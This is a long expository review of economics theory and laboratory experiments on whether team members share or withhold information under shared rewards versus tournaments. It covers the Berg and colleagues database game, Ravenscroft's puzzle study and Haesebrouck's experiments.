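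Now suppose Ada finds proof that the world favours B. If she shows it to Boris, they switch to B, neither works, and each expects 1.25. If she hides it, they stay with A, Boris works while she secretly doesn't, and she expects 4.5. Boris loses 4.5. Ada gains by withholding the proof even though it is verifiable and the two authors share the project and its reward.

Boris may not be able to tell from Ada's silence that she is hiding proof, because each author finds proof only some of the time. If the chance is 20%, she is usually silent because she knows nothing. Even if he expects her to hide proof of B, her silence lowers his estimate of A's quality only from 0.6 to about 0.56, and he still finds it worth working. Both may also have the proof and hide it, in which case they stay with A although each privately knows that B is better. Blanes i Vidal and Möller describe this outcome in an earlier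 draft of the working paper.

One remedy is to reward the person who brings the unwelcome evidence by giving an author everything the project earns if only that author reports proof of B. Ada would then expect 2.5 from speaking up, which is still less than the 4.5 she expects from staying silent. But if Boris has the proof too, she would get nothing by staying silent. With these numbers, she reports the proof if there is at least a 62% chance that he has it. Blanes i Vidal and Möller find that rewarding a lone dissenter in this way achieves the best outcome in the widest range of cases. They assume that nobody can end up owing money. Without that limit, a large enough fine on members who stay silent when a colleague reports would solve the problem.

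Larger teams free ride more, but they can still share more information if pay depends on who reported what. Otherwise, they share less, as we would also expect from the 1/n condition.

If rewarding dissent is not enough, a manager who collects the evidence in confidence may do best to bias the choice. The manager can pick B when nobody has evidence. Members then have no reason to hide proof of B, since silence no longer keeps a colleague working on A. When motivation matters even more, the manager does better to stay with A even if one member has proved that B is better, and to keep that proof from the other member. Ada then has no reason to hide her proof, because reporting it does not reduce Boris's effort. Blanes i Vidal and Möller call this favouritism towards the original project a "motivational bias".

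Their models give different results when members' efforts reinforce one another. In the working paper, stronger reinforcement makes the best outcome easier to achieve. In *Team adaptation* (2016), which compares an existing project with a possibly better alternative, stronger reinforcement makes teams more likely to cling to the existing one. Better-informed members also communicate less in the 2016 model, which is discouraging for employers who hope to solve the problem by giving the team more information.

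### Working together again

The partners so far work together only once. In a long relationship, a shared reward gives each partner a reason to discipline the other, because a colleague's slacking cuts everyone's pay. Suppose the pair who split their output equally can each tell afterwards how hard the other worked. If both work 10, each gains 50 per project. If Ada does only 5 while Boris does 10, she gains 62.5 on that project. Boris can respond by doing 5 on every later project, which leaves her with 37.5 each time. His threat is believable because 5 is his best choice once he stops expecting more from her. Ada would gain 12.5 once and lose 12.5 on each later project, so she keeps working if the chance of another project together is always at least one half.

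Che and Yoo (2001) used this to argue for joint pay in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*. When workers share the same luck, a one-off encounter favours comparing them, but joint pay can still be the cheaper way to get effort from people who keep working together. In a tournament, Ada has no reason to punish Boris for slacking, because his slacking helps her win. Repeated contact may instead help them keep an agreement to take it easy.

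The prospect of future projects can also keep reports honest. Suppose Boris can work out the true productivity from the final output in the projects where it is equally likely to be 6 or 14. If Ada claims 14 when it is 6, he works 7 instead of 3, and she gains 12. If he never believes her again, she loses an average of 4 on each later project. She therefore tells the truth if the chance of another project is always at least 75%. This condition is stricter than the one that keeps her working.

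Withholding is harder to deter in this way than lying. The results eventually expose a false productivity figure, and Boris can respond to it. But if Ada never mentions the seminar comments and the paper fails, Boris may never learn that she withheld them, because the paper could have failed for many other reasons.

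## A direct laboratory test of sharing under both schemes

In theory, a tournament rewards withholding information, while a shared reward often makes sharing it worthwhile. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013) tested these predictions by having 100 people each play the same information game under both schemes. People shared less in the tournament, but they still shared a good deal. The researchers concluded that shared rewards work mainly by making people punish bad behaviour, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

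### The database game

Each pair of players has to complete a small database with four entries, one for every combination of two yes-or-no characteristics. Each entry records whether that combination is a "target". (Berg and colleagues had American security agencies in mind, and one of their examples combines a nationality with a language.) Each player privately receives some of the entries. At the end of the round, both players have to state whether each combination is a target, and an answer counts as accurate only if it is right about all four.

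In each round, the players first decide, at the same time, how many entries to send at $1 each. The $1 stands for the time, trouble and reluctance that sharing involves at work. The players then fill in the entries by hand, and the program accepts any values, true or false. Both take the accuracy test with their own entries and the ones they received shown on the screen. Afterwards they learn whose answer was accurate, who earned a bonus and what they spent on sharing. They have to work out from these results whether the entries they received were true.

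Berg and colleagues count a falsification when a player sends at least one entry that matches none of the player's own. A made-up entry that is correct by chance still counts, because the definition depends on what the sender knew. Players could see their own entries while they typed and did not have to send anything, so the researchers treat every falsification as deliberate, although an accidental click would also count.

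Under the shared reward, both players get $12 if either of them is accurate. In the tournament, the first accurate player gets $24 and the other gets nothing. Either way, the experimenter pays $24 whenever at least one player is accurate, so the schemes differ only in who gets the money.

The amount of information also varied. With small endowments, each player received two entries and the partner received the other two, so together they held the whole database. With large endowments, each player received four entries drawn at random with replacement, so a player usually held some duplicates and had some entries in common with the partner.

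Participants played 16 rounds in each of the four combinations of pay scheme and endowment. About half began with the shared reward and the rest with the tournament, and everyone switched schemes and got a new partner every 16 rounds. Endowments were small in the first 32 rounds and large in the last 32. At the end, a roll of two dice picked one of the 64 rounds, and each participant received only their earnings from that round.

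### Payoffs in a single round

Suppose Ada and Boris are paired and have small endowments. The payoffs below follow from the published rules if players share only true entries, believe what they receive, guess anything they don't know by tossing a fair coin, and are equally likely to finish first when both are accurate.

Ada lacks two entries. If Boris sends neither, she guesses both correctly a quarter of the time. If he sends one, she gets both right half the time, and if he sends both, she always does. The same goes for Boris.

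In the tournament, if neither player shares, Ada alone is accurate with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Both are accurate with probability 1/16, and she then wins half the time. Her chance of winning the prize is therefore 7/32, worth $5.25. If both share everything, both are accurate, so each expects $12 minus the $2 cost, or $10. If only Boris shares, Ada is certain to be accurate and loses only when he guesses correctly and finishes first, which has probability 1/8. She expects $21 and he expects $3 − $2 = $1.

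The table gives Ada's expected payoff in dollars for every combination:

| | Boris sends 0 | Boris sends 1 | Boris sends 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament** | | | |
| Ada sends 0 | 5.25 | 10.50 | 21.00 |
| Ada sends 1 | 3.50 | 8.00 | 17.00 |
| Ada sends 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| **Shared reward** | | | |
| Ada sends 0 | 5.25 | 7.50 | 12.00 |
| Ada sends 1 | 6.50 | 8.00 | 11.00 |
| Ada sends 2 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

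In the tournament, Ada does best by sending nothing, whatever Boris does, so withholding is a dominant strategy, as it was for the contestants that Kovenock and colleagues studied. Both players then get $5.25, although they would get $10 each if both shared everything. Berg and colleagues' model also predicts no sharing in the tournament. Withholding is dominant regardless of the assumption about ties. If Ada were always faster than Boris, she would win whenever she was accurate, and each entry she sent would still cost her $1. If she were always slower, helping him would cost her more than it does in the table.

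Under the shared reward, one player who shares everything guarantees the bonus for both. If Boris sends nothing or only one entry, Ada's best choice is to send both of hers, which leaves her with $10. If he sends both, her best choice is to send nothing and collect $12. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player sends both entries and the other sends none, and each player would rather be the one who sends none. Partners who took turns would average $11 each.

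If the players cannot coordinate, there is also an equilibrium in which each sends both entries about 70% of the time and nothing otherwise. Both would then send nothing in about 9% of rounds. Self-interested players would therefore be expected to send an average of one entry each if they divide the job perfectly and about 1.4 if they cannot, rather than share everything.

Berg and colleagues point out that these predictions do not depend much on the exact cost of an entry. Under shared rewards, if Boris sends nothing, Ada does better to send both entries as long as each costs no more than about $3.40. In the tournament, she would do better to withhold even if sending were free.

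### Whether a lie could pay

Berg and colleagues argue that falsification never maximises a player's payoff, because withholding an entry always costs less than sending a false one. Their claim holds under the shared reward, where misleading Boris lowers Ada's own chance of a bonus. In the tournament, it holds only if Boris would not believe the lie.

Suppose Boris has sent both his entries, so Ada knows the whole database. If she sends nothing, he still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and she expects $21. If she pays $1 to send one false entry and he believes it, he cannot be accurate, so she wins $24 for certain and keeps $23. A believed lie raises her expected earnings whenever her own chance of being accurate is above one third, so even one true entry from Boris is enough.

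The gain disappears if Boris suspects her of lying. An entry has only two possible values, so if he knows she is lying, he also knows the truth, and she has paid $1 to help him. Still, some lies in the tournament may be self-interested.

They also propose a motive of their own. A player might think the partner counts the entries received but cannot tell whether they are true. Withholding entries would then provoke the partner, while sending false ones would look cooperative and also spoil the partner's answer.

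### How much people shared

The tournament reduced sharing by about 21% with small endowments and 34% with large ones. Both differences remained clearly significant after allowing for dependence between rounds played by the same pair.

| | Shared reward | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Average entries sent per player, small endowments | 1.616 | 1.284 |
| Average entries sent per player, large endowments | 1.721 | 1.140 |
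| Rounds in which neither player sent anything, small endowments | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| Rounds in which neither player sent anything, large endowments | 16% | 35% |

About half the answers were accurate in the tournaments, and accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher under the shared reward. Few players falsified in either scheme, but falsification was much more common in the tournaments.

The scheme had a smaller effect than the payoffs suggest. In the tournament with small endowments, self-interested players should have sent nothing, but participants sent 64% of what they could. The low stakes may explain some of this, since participants lost little by being kind or not bothering to calculate. Withholding from a partner who shares everything gains a player $11 in that round, but each round had only one chance in 64 of counting toward pay, so the average gain was about 17 cents.

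Players also knew that they would meet the same partner again. Berg and colleagues paid for a random round partly so that people would treat each round as a one-off, but this does not remove the reason to think ahead. *Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* finds that paying for one randomly chosen round makes players give more weight to the present when the length of the game is also random. Here every treatment lasted 16 rounds and each round was equally likely to count, so a player who expected a partner to return favours had the same reason to share early as if every round had been paid.

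Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. In their model of "rational cooperation", players cooperate more in the first game when more of the money is at stake in the second. Cooperation between people who will meet again is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about money.

### Sharing more than one pair needs

Under the shared reward with small endowments, players paid for an average of 1.616 entries each, while a perfectly coordinated pair would have sent one each. Berg and colleagues nevertheless call this level of sharing nearly optimal.

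The extra entries may have been useful as insurance, because people often got the answer wrong even when they had plenty of information. If every entry had been true and believed, an average of 1.616 entries would have made 81% to 86% of answers correct, depending on how the sharing was spread across players. The actual rate was about 65% to 70%. Roughly one in five of the answers that should have been right was wrong because of a lie, misplaced distrust or a simple mistake. At that rate, a second full sharer raises the pair's expected bonuses by about $2.60 at a cost of $2, but personally gets back only about $1.30, so a self-interested player would still leave the sharing to the partner.

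The same calculation for the tournament with small endowments gives an expected accuracy of 64% to 73%, but actual accuracy was around 50%. The tournament lost a larger proportion of answers than the shared reward did, which fits its higher rate of falsification.

Berg and colleagues report that speed decided fewer than 3% of the 1,600 tournament rounds, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Speed decides a tournament only when both players are accurate. If each player was accurate half the time, independently of the other, both would have been accurate in about a quarter of the rounds. Pairs that swapped true entries should have been accurate together even more often. Either the accuracy rates or the figure for speed must mean something different from what the text suggests.

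### How people responded to the last round

For each treatment, Berg and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how the number of entries a player sent depended on both players' sharing and falsification in the previous round and on whether the player's answer was accurate. Each regression used 750 observations (50 pairs over rounds 2 to 16).

Players were consistent in how much they shared from round to round. With small endowments, each extra entry a player sent in one round predicted about half an extra entry in the next (0.523 under the shared reward and 0.507 in the tournament).

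Players also responded to their partners. For each extra entry that the partner had sent in the previous round, a player sent this many more:

| | Shared reward | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Small endowments | 0.258 | 0.231 |
| Large endowments | 0.382 | 0.206 |

People shared more with a partner who had shared more, a pattern called conditional cooperation. All four estimates of this response are clearly above zero. The response was almost the same under the two schemes when endowments were small, but stronger under the shared reward when endowments were large (p = 0.044).

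These numbers imply that the effects of a good round last for several rounds. If both players send one extra entry in one round of the small-endowment game with the shared reward, each sends about 0.78 more in the next round (0.523 + 0.258) and about 0.48 more in the third round after the increase. A pair can therefore start a run of sharing after a lucky round or end one after a bad round, and Berg and colleagues describe both patterns. With small endowments, an accurate answer in one round also raised the chance of another in the next by 20 percentage points under the shared reward and 15 in the tournament.

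The two schemes differed most in how players reacted to a lie. If the partner had lied in the previous round, a player with a small endowment sent 0.434 fewer entries under the shared reward but only 0.016 fewer in the tournament, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0115). The reduction of 0.434 is enough to cancel the effect of a partner having shared the average number of entries.

In the tournaments, by contrast, an accurate answer in the previous round predicted 0.142 more shared entries when endowments were small and 0.211 more when they were large. Both estimates are significantly higher than their counterparts under the shared reward. Berg and colleagues infer that competitive pay need not destroy sharing as long as people succeed often enough.

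Players also sometimes lied in response to what their partner had done. With small endowments, players in the tournament were more likely to falsify entries after their partner had falsified some. Under the shared reward, players were less likely to falsify entries after a partner's lie and more likely to do so after their partner had withheld entries.

### The punishment explanation

Berg and colleagues conclude from these estimates that a shared reward sustains sharing mainly through the threat of retaliation, and does little to make people more inclined to share or more willing to return a favour. They argue that because everybody loses when someone lies or withholds information, people notice and retaliate. In questionnaires after the experiment, players whose partners had withheld or lied reported more anger and frustration under the shared reward than in the tournament. The explanation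 resembles Che and Yoo's argument that joint pay gives colleagues a reason to discipline one another.

But the estimates don't show that retaliation raised sharing. A player who sends fewer entries after being lied to reduces sharing. Retaliation raises the total only if fear of it stops enough people from lying or withholding, and the regressions don't measure that fear. Players lied less under the shared reward, but fear of retaliation isn't needed to explain this, because a lie there reduces the liar's own chance of a bonus.

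The payoffs alone could explain the difference in sharing. If Boris sends nothing, Ada gains $4.75 by sending both her entries under the shared reward but loses $4.25 in the tournament. Sharing in the first round of each treatment would test the two explanations better than sharing in later rounds, because nobody yet has a new partner's lie to punish. The regressions omit that round because there is no previous round to draw on.

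The pattern across endowments also counts against the punishment explanation. With large endowments, the estimated response to a lie was indistinguishable from zero under both schemes, yet the difference in sharing between the schemes grew, from 0.33 entries per player with small endowments to 0.58 with large ones. If retaliation produced most of that difference, the difference should have shrunk. Berg and colleagues attribute the missing response to imprecision, since players rarely lied when endowments were large, but punishing rare lies can hardly explain a large gap in sharing.

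The coefficient of −0.434 also rests on a small number of lies. The researchers estimated dozens of coefficients across four treatments and three outcomes, and a few would look different between the schemes by chance. The p-value of 0.0115 is therefore less persuasive than it would be for a single planned comparison.

The comparison may also understate how much players in the tournament minded a lie. They could usually detect one only by getting the answer wrong, and the regression estimates the effect of accuracy separately. If a lie turned an accurate answer into an inaccurate one, the expected drop in sharing in the tournament is about 0.016 + 0.142, or 0.16 entries, which is ten times 0.016 but still well below 0.434. For the same reason, players may have shared more after a success because it showed that their partner had been honest. A player who received two entries, relied on both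 and got the right answer has learned that the partner told the truth.

The paper's conclusion also goes further than the estimates support. It describes shared rewards as working through retaliatory withholding and retaliatory falsification. With small endowments, however, players answered lies with lies in the tournament rather than under shared rewards.

### Why the estimates are not causal

The experimenters assigned the pay schemes, so the difference in average sharing is an effect of the schemes. But each partner chose how to act in the previous round, partly in response to the player whose behaviour the regression is supposed to explain.

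Suppose Ada always sends two entries and ignores Boris, while Boris copies her previous choice. In other pairs, a player who always sends nothing is matched with a copier. Across these pairs, the copiers' past sharing would predict the steady players' current sharing very well, even though the steady players never react to anyone. Controlling for a player's own previous choice removes some of this problem, but one round is an imperfect measure of how much someone tends to share. The coefficient of about 0.5 on a player's own previous sharing is similarly ambiguous. Berg and colleagues read it as persistence or a preference for sharing, but it could show only that some people share more than others.

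Adding a separate baseline for each participant would not fully solve this. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) reanalyses Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, in which 110 participants each played 20 rounds. Participants may learn as they play, so what they faced in earlier rounds can affect their later choices. Standard regressions with individual baselines may then be biased, even when the underlying relationships are linear. Berg and colleagues' players could also learn over their 64 rounds, and they carried their experience from one partner to the next.

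A cleaner test of conditional cooperation would replace some partners with a computer that shares or withholds at random, so that players' reactions could be attributed to what their partner did. The existing estimates still describe how sharing changes over time, and they show that people in the tournament did not behave as if they had settled on withholding.

### The order of the treatments

Everyone played under both schemes, so the comparison does not depend on whether one group happened to include more generous people. But experience under one scheme can affect behaviour under the next. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes some experiments in which comparing the same people under different conditions gives the same result as comparing different people under each condition, and others in which it does not.

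Berg and colleagues found that the group that began with the shared reward sent more entries in the shared-reward treatments than the group that began with the tournament, but significantly fewer in the tournament with large endowments. They cautiously suggest that an early experience of cooperative pay makes people more responsive to good and bad behaviour. They infer that an organisation with a competitive history, such as a government department formed from rival agencies, may respond slowly to cooperative incentives.

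A gradual decline in everyone's sharing over the session is a simpler explanation that also fits these results, without any lasting effect of the first scheme. Both groups alternated between the schemes, so the group that began with the shared reward played each shared-reward treatment 16 rounds earlier than the other group. It played the large-endowment tournament 16 rounds later than the other group, as the last treatment of the session. A gradual decline would therefore lead this group to share more under the shared reward and less in that tournament, as it did.

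The order of the schemes does not seriously threaten the main finding, since each scheme came first for about half of the participants and the same alternation continued with large endowments. The comparison between the two groups in the first 16 rounds is the least exposed to carry-over, because no one had yet experienced the other scheme.

### Whether more information reduced sharing

When the endowment doubled, the average number of entries shared under the shared reward rose from 1.616 to 1.721, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.277). In the tournament, the average fell from 1.284 to 1.140 (p = 0.016). Berg and colleagues call this a "less-is-more" effect and warn that government agencies that collect more data may communicate less.

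The large endowments always came in the second half of the session, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more information from that of 32 rounds of practice, boredom or disappointment. If sharing tends to fall over a session, the comparison would understate sharing under the large endowments.

The large endowment also added less information than its name suggests, because four draws with replacement from four entries give a player an average of only 2.7 different entries, compared with two under the small endowment. A given entry has only a 32% chance of being new to the partner, whereas with small endowments it was always new. Sharing an entry costs $1 in both cases, but with large endowments it is much less likely to tell the partner anything new, so it is not surprising that people did not share more entries.

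A player who cares only about money would share very little here, even under the shared reward. Suppose Ada holds three different entries, the most common case, and Boris sends nothing. Sending all three costs her $3 and raises her expected bonus by about $2.30, so she ends up about 70 cents worse off. In the tournament, sending them would leave her about $5.30 worse off. Players who like their partners a little or feel that sharing is right might give up 70 cents but not $5.30. The size of the loss can therefore explain why the schemes differed so much with large endowments, without any punishment.

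One of Berg and colleagues' findings fits this calculation. Under the shared reward with large endowments, players who held more different entries shared much less. They suggest that these players felt able to manage alone, which is reasonable given the payoffs. A player who holds three of the four entries is accurate half the time without help, so a partner's accuracy adds less to the chance of a bonus. Pairs therefore missed out on entries from the players who had the most to offer.

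The researchers' statements about accuracy conflict. According to the results section, accuracy was significantly lower with large endowments under both schemes. According to the conclusion, large endowments lowered accuracy under the shared reward but raised it by almost seven percentage points in the tournaments. Referees might have caught the contradiction, but RePEc's index of Nathan Berg's publications lists no journal version of the study.

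The design itself gives reason to expect lower accuracy under the shared reward. A large endowment raises the accuracy of a player who receives no information from their partner and guesses the rest from 25% to 46%. But it lowers the accuracy of pairs who share everything from 100% to about 81%, because in 38% of rounds at least one of the four entries is missing from both players' draws.

If players had been honest and trusting, the amounts of sharing that Berg and colleagues observed under the shared reward would have made them accurate at least 81% of the time with small endowments and about two thirds of the time with large ones. This drop in accuracy does not show that the extra information distracted players or discouraged them from sharing. In the tournaments, the same calculation gives at least 64% with small endowments and about 59% with large ones. Players also lied less with large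 endowments, so actual accuracy could have risen or fallen. To test whether more information reduces sharing, an experiment would have to give players more facts that their partners still lacked.

The game also leaves out most of the ways colleagues persuade each other to share. Partners were anonymous and could send only database entries, so they could not ask for help, promise to return a favour, complain about a lie or explain how to solve the problem.

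## Experiments in which colleagues can talk and teach

Colleagues pass on much of what they know by talking, including skills that take explaining. Several researchers have therefore let people talk while they work, unlike Berg and colleagues' players. In their experiments, a shared reward improves results mainly by getting people to pool what they know, and even a tiny prize for rank makes them more guarded.

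By the early 1960s, two dozen studies had compared cooperative and competitive rewards, and they were about evenly divided on which made groups more productive. Miller and Hamblin (1963), in *Interdependence, Differential Rewarding, and Productivity*, suspected that the answer depended on how much group members needed one another. In some of their groups, each member held different clues, so members depended on each other. In others, members could work alone. They also varied how unequally they paid the members. According to Ravenscroft's 1989 doctoral dissertation, *Incentive Plans and Multi-Agent Information Sharing*, unequal pay lowered productivity when members depended on each other and made no difference when they did not.

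Ravenscroft also describes an unpublished study in which people collated booklets without talking. Each person had to complete a data card before starting on the next set of pages, and could fill in the next person's card as a favour. People on a shared reward filled in more than twice as many cards for each other as people on piece rates or in tournaments, and they produced more. When the researchers removed the cards, the pay scheme no longer affected output, so the shared reward had raised output only because the cards gave people an easy way to help each other.

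### Solving puzzles with and without talking

Ravenscroft tested whether conversation works in the same way. In groups of three, 377 students solved progressive matrices, intelligence-test puzzles in which one picks the shape that completes a pattern. People can solve them alone, but a short explanation of how the patterns work had helped in a pilot test. The students did six sets of ten puzzles, with three minutes per set. A lottery at the end decided which three sets counted for pay.

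Under the shared reward, each correct answer added 25 cents to a pool that the group split equally. In the tournament, the member with the most correct answers in a set got $2.50, the next $1.50 and the last 50 cents. A colleague's extra correct answer was worth about 8 cents to a member under the shared reward, but in the tournament it could cost the member $1 if it moved the colleague ahead. Average pay was similar, because a group needed 18 correct answers out of 30 to earn as much from the pool as the tournament paid out, and the groups that could talk averaged 19 to 21.

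In half of the conditions, group members could talk to each other at any time, and in the other half they sat apart. Half of the groups also had a trained member, whom the experimenters had privately taught the logic of the puzzles and a quick way to solve them. The students learned their scores only in the last three sets, when those in the tournament also learned their rank. The table gives the average number of correct answers per person, out of 30.

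| | First three sets | Last three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, could talk | 19.39 | 20.85 |
| Shared reward, could not talk | 15.96 | 18.51 |
| Tournament, could talk | 15.86 | 17.28 |
| Tournament, could not talk | 16.11 | 18.05 |

The shared reward raised performance only when people could talk. In groups that could talk, members on a shared reward got about 3.5 more answers right (more than 20%) than members in a tournament. The schemes did not differ significantly in groups that could not talk (p = 0.85 in the first three sets and 0.42 in the last three). Being able to talk made no significant difference in the tournament.

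Ravenscroft's tests treat three people who solved puzzles together as if they were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the gap of 3.5 answers is still about four standard errors wide if each group of three counts as a single observation.

The two rows without talking also show no sign of free riding, although each member kept only a third of what they earned for the pool. This is weak evidence about effort in general, because students have little reason to slack off during three minutes of puzzles, and how many they solve in that time depends mostly on ability.

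Ravenscroft had expected low-ranked students in the tournament to become discouraged once they learned their rank, but tournament scores rose. The students always got their scores in the second half, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from feedback rather than practice. Scores stayed at about 20 in the groups that shared a reward and could talk but had no trained member. Ravenscroft suggests that these students had already learned from each other what the feedback could have taught them.

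### Teaching or swapping answers

The students who talked may have taught each other how to solve the puzzles, or they may have swapped answers or divided the ten puzzles between them. The spread of scores within groups suggests swapping. Ravenscroft's figures for the first three sets imply a standard deviation of about half a correct answer in groups that had a shared reward and could talk, and about three answers in all the others. Teaching would narrow the gap between members, but it would rarely give three people almost identical scores. Ravenscroft did not test each student alone at the end, which would have shown how much of the skill they had passed on to each other.

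If Boris will have to value the next company without Ada, it matters to the bank whether she explains her method or just gives him the answer, though the choice hardly affects whether today's valuation is correct.

Having a trained member did not help the groups. In the first three sets in which students shared a reward and could talk, groups with a trained member averaged 18.6 correct answers per person, and groups without one averaged 20.1. Some trained members were not even the best in their own group. The students mostly shared something other than the explanation Ravenscroft had given the trained members.

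### Who said they shared

After the last set, the students answered a questionnaire about whether the experimenter had given them information about the task and, if so, whether they had passed it on. More than a third of the untrained students said they had received some, probably because everyone had heard a general introduction. Ravenscroft counted them too, reasoning that what matters is whether people share what they believe to be useful. The first three rows of the table cover only students who could talk and who said they had received information. The last row covers a wider group of students who could talk and who said whether they had worked out a rule for the puzzles alone or with their group.

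| | Shared reward | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Shared their information | 46 of 58 (79%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Trained members who shared | 7 of 18 (39%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Untrained members who shared | 39 of 40 (98%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Worked out a rule with their group | 59 of 88 (67%) | 9 of 70 (13%) |

These are self-reports, but they fit with what colleagues said. In 48 of the 55 groups with complete answers, the members agreed on whether anyone had shared information.

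The difference between the schemes is large in every row, including for the trained members. But most trained members kept their training to themselves even under a shared reward, which Ravenscroft had not expected and could not explain. They may not have felt any better at the puzzles than the others, or they may have thought that the others did not deserve to profit from their knowledge. The comparison with untrained members is shaky, because it includes only 38 trained members and, of the untrained students, only those who misread the question.

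Under the shared reward, the most common reason students gave for sharing or withholding information was to get the most correct answers for the group (30 students, compared with 10 in the tournament). In the tournament, it was to earn more money (21, compared with 5). Nine students under the shared reward and none in the tournament mentioned fairness. But 26 students under the shared reward and 14 in the tournament said that they had been told not to talk or hadn't known that the others lacked the information, so some colleagues may stay silent because they don't realize that they have anything to tell.

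Ravenscroft and Susan Haka, who had supervised the dissertation, reported the same main result in a 1996 article on the matrix experiment. People shared more and performed better when they had a shared reward and could talk, but talking did not raise productivity in the tournament.

### Teaching compared with other help

People may be more reluctant to teach than to help in other ways. *Knowledge Sharing* (Haesebrouck, 2016) describes an experiment, run with Van den Abbeele and Williamson, in which 83 people solved number puzzles and then chose how many of seven puzzles to help a partner with. Helping with a puzzle raised the pair's total earnings but cost the helper something. For some helpers, helping only let the partner keep working on the puzzle, while for others it also showed the partner the helper's written description of how to solve it. The money at stake was the same in both cases.

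When partners could not give anything back, the odds of offering more help were 2.7 times as high if the help involved no teaching (one-tailed p = 0.04). When partners could pay the helper a reward, this reluctance to teach disappeared, and helpers who taught expected a larger reward than those who helped without teaching (€6.54 on average, compared with €5.77). Partners did not pay more for being taught, except perhaps those who hadn't enjoyed solving the puzzles themselves. Haesebrouck and colleagues suggest that people see their knowledge as part of who they are, so they are reluctant to give it away for nothing but also trust that others will repay them for it.

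The statistical evidence is weak, because the main results are only just significant on a one-tailed test. If the effect is real, the cost of telling, k, includes more than time, and Ada might withhold some facts that would take only a minute to explain, even under a shared reward. The same reluctance to give away knowledge could help explain how Ravenscroft's trained members behaved, although they had spent only a few minutes learning.

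### Better information under each pay scheme

If pay decides whether people use what they know for the team, giving them more information should help under a shared reward and could backfire in a tournament. Drake, Haka and Ravenscroft (1999), in *Cost system and incentive structure effects on innovation, efficiency and profitability*, tested this with two accounting systems. Activity-based costing traces a firm's costs to the activities that cause them, such as setting up a machine. Volume-based costing mostly spreads costs in proportion to how much the firm produces, so workers learn less from it about what causes costs.

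Cutting the cost of an activity often takes several workers acting together. In Drake and colleagues' experiment, profits were highest when groups had detailed cost information and group-based pay, and lowest when they had the same information and tournament pay. The pay scheme mattered less when the cost information was cruder. These results support the idea that extra information can do harm in a tournament more firmly than Berg and colleagues' "less-is-more" effect, which practice or boredom could explain. But the workers got their information from the accounting system, so the results concern whether people act together on what they learn, and show only indirectly whether they would tell a colleague something the colleague did not know.

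### Job titles and speaking up

Haesebrouck, Cools and Van den Abbeele's *Status differences and knowledge transfer* (2018) examines whether pay can make up for differences in status between colleagues, meaning how much others respect and admire a person. An earlier version, in Haesebrouck's dissertation, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers put 168 business students into 84 pairs and asked them to find and correct mistakes in a company's payroll spreadsheet. Each partner had different information about the company, and a pair could find the most errors by combining it. The students examined the spreadsheet alone for five minutes, then kept working for another fifteen, during which they could message each other. Independent coders read the messages to measure how much knowledge the partners had shared.

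In half of the pairs, one student was randomly assigned to be a manager at head office and the other a newly hired junior assistant at a regional office. In the rest, both were simply employees. The titles gave nobody any power or expertise, but they did create a perceived difference in status. On a scale where 100 meant that only one's own role was admired and 0 that only the partner's was, managers put themselves at 83, assistants at 18 and employees at about 52. Each corrected error earned €1. In half of the pairs, this went to the student who found the error, and in the other half the two students pooled these earnings and split them equally.

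When the partners had equal titles, the amount of knowledge they shared did not differ significantly between the two pay schemes. Under the shared reward, partners with unequal titles shared significantly more. They were also more constructive and less formal with each other, managers paid more attention to what assistants said, and assistants spoke up more. Pairs that shared more knowledge found more errors.

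Because the individual reward here was a piece rate, equals had little reason to withhold information. The experiment had no tournament, so it cannot show whether equals would also share with a rival. But it does show that people sometimes keep quiet for reasons unrelated to pay. For example, an assistant may say nothing because they think a manager won't listen, even if speaking up has no downside.

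### A very small prize for rank

*The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations* reports an experiment that tests whether ranking people makes them share less than paying them only for what they produce. The experiment added a bonus for rank to a piece rate in half of the groups. Two other experiments don't make this comparison, since Haesebrouck and colleagues compared a shared reward with a piece rate, and Ravenscroft compared a shared reward with a tournament.

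In the Sales Game, 718 online workers played in groups of six as salespeople for three companies in turn. Each company had 20 software products, and the players had to find out which ones customers valued. In each of 15 rounds per company, a player pitched three products to a customer and saw how many points each one earned. The player then decided which of the five colleagues to share these results with. Two players could see each other's results only if both had agreed to share. The program displayed the results, so players could not falsify them.

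Every player earned a cent per 100 points, about $6.80 on average. In the groups with a bonus, the three highest scorers also received 50, 30 and 10 cents, an average of 15 cents per player in the group. In simulations, players who looked at the results of three or more colleagues earned more than 15 cents extra from points alone.

Even players who cared only about the bonus had no good reason to withhold their results. If Ada and Boris swap results, both get better at choosing products and gain an advantage over the other four players, though not over each other. In a group of six, unlike in a pair, a player who refuses to swap falls behind those who do.

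Yet the bonus reduced sharing. Each player had 70 chances to share per company. Without the bonus, players at the first company used about 60 of them. With it, they used 8.9 fewer at the first company and 12.4 fewer at each of the second and third. All three differences were highly significant.

The game also recorded how often players tried to look at a colleague's results, so seeking information can be measured separately from sharing it. Players in the groups with a bonus made 3.5 fewer attempts at the first company (p = 0.05) and 4.4 fewer at the second (p = 0.016). But players who had refused to share with a colleague knew that they could not see that colleague's results, so they had no reason to try. After adjusting for how much each player had shared, the difference disappeared at the first two companies, and at the third the players with a bonus tried slightly more often. This adjustment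 is imperfect because the bonus itself changed how much people shared. Still, the most natural reading is that the bonus made people less willing to give information but no less keen to get it.

The researcher also varied the products' value from one company to the next, so that sales steadily worsened in some groups and improved in others. These changes had no effect on sharing or seeking, with or without the bonus. Earlier researchers had seen employees in troubled firms write to fewer people, and the results suggest that competition among employees may have contributed more to this than the shortage of money.

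The loss of sharing had a limited effect on scores, and the bonus had no direct effect on them. But after product values changed, players with the bonus scored lower whether the values had risen or fallen, while players without it scored lower only when the values had risen.

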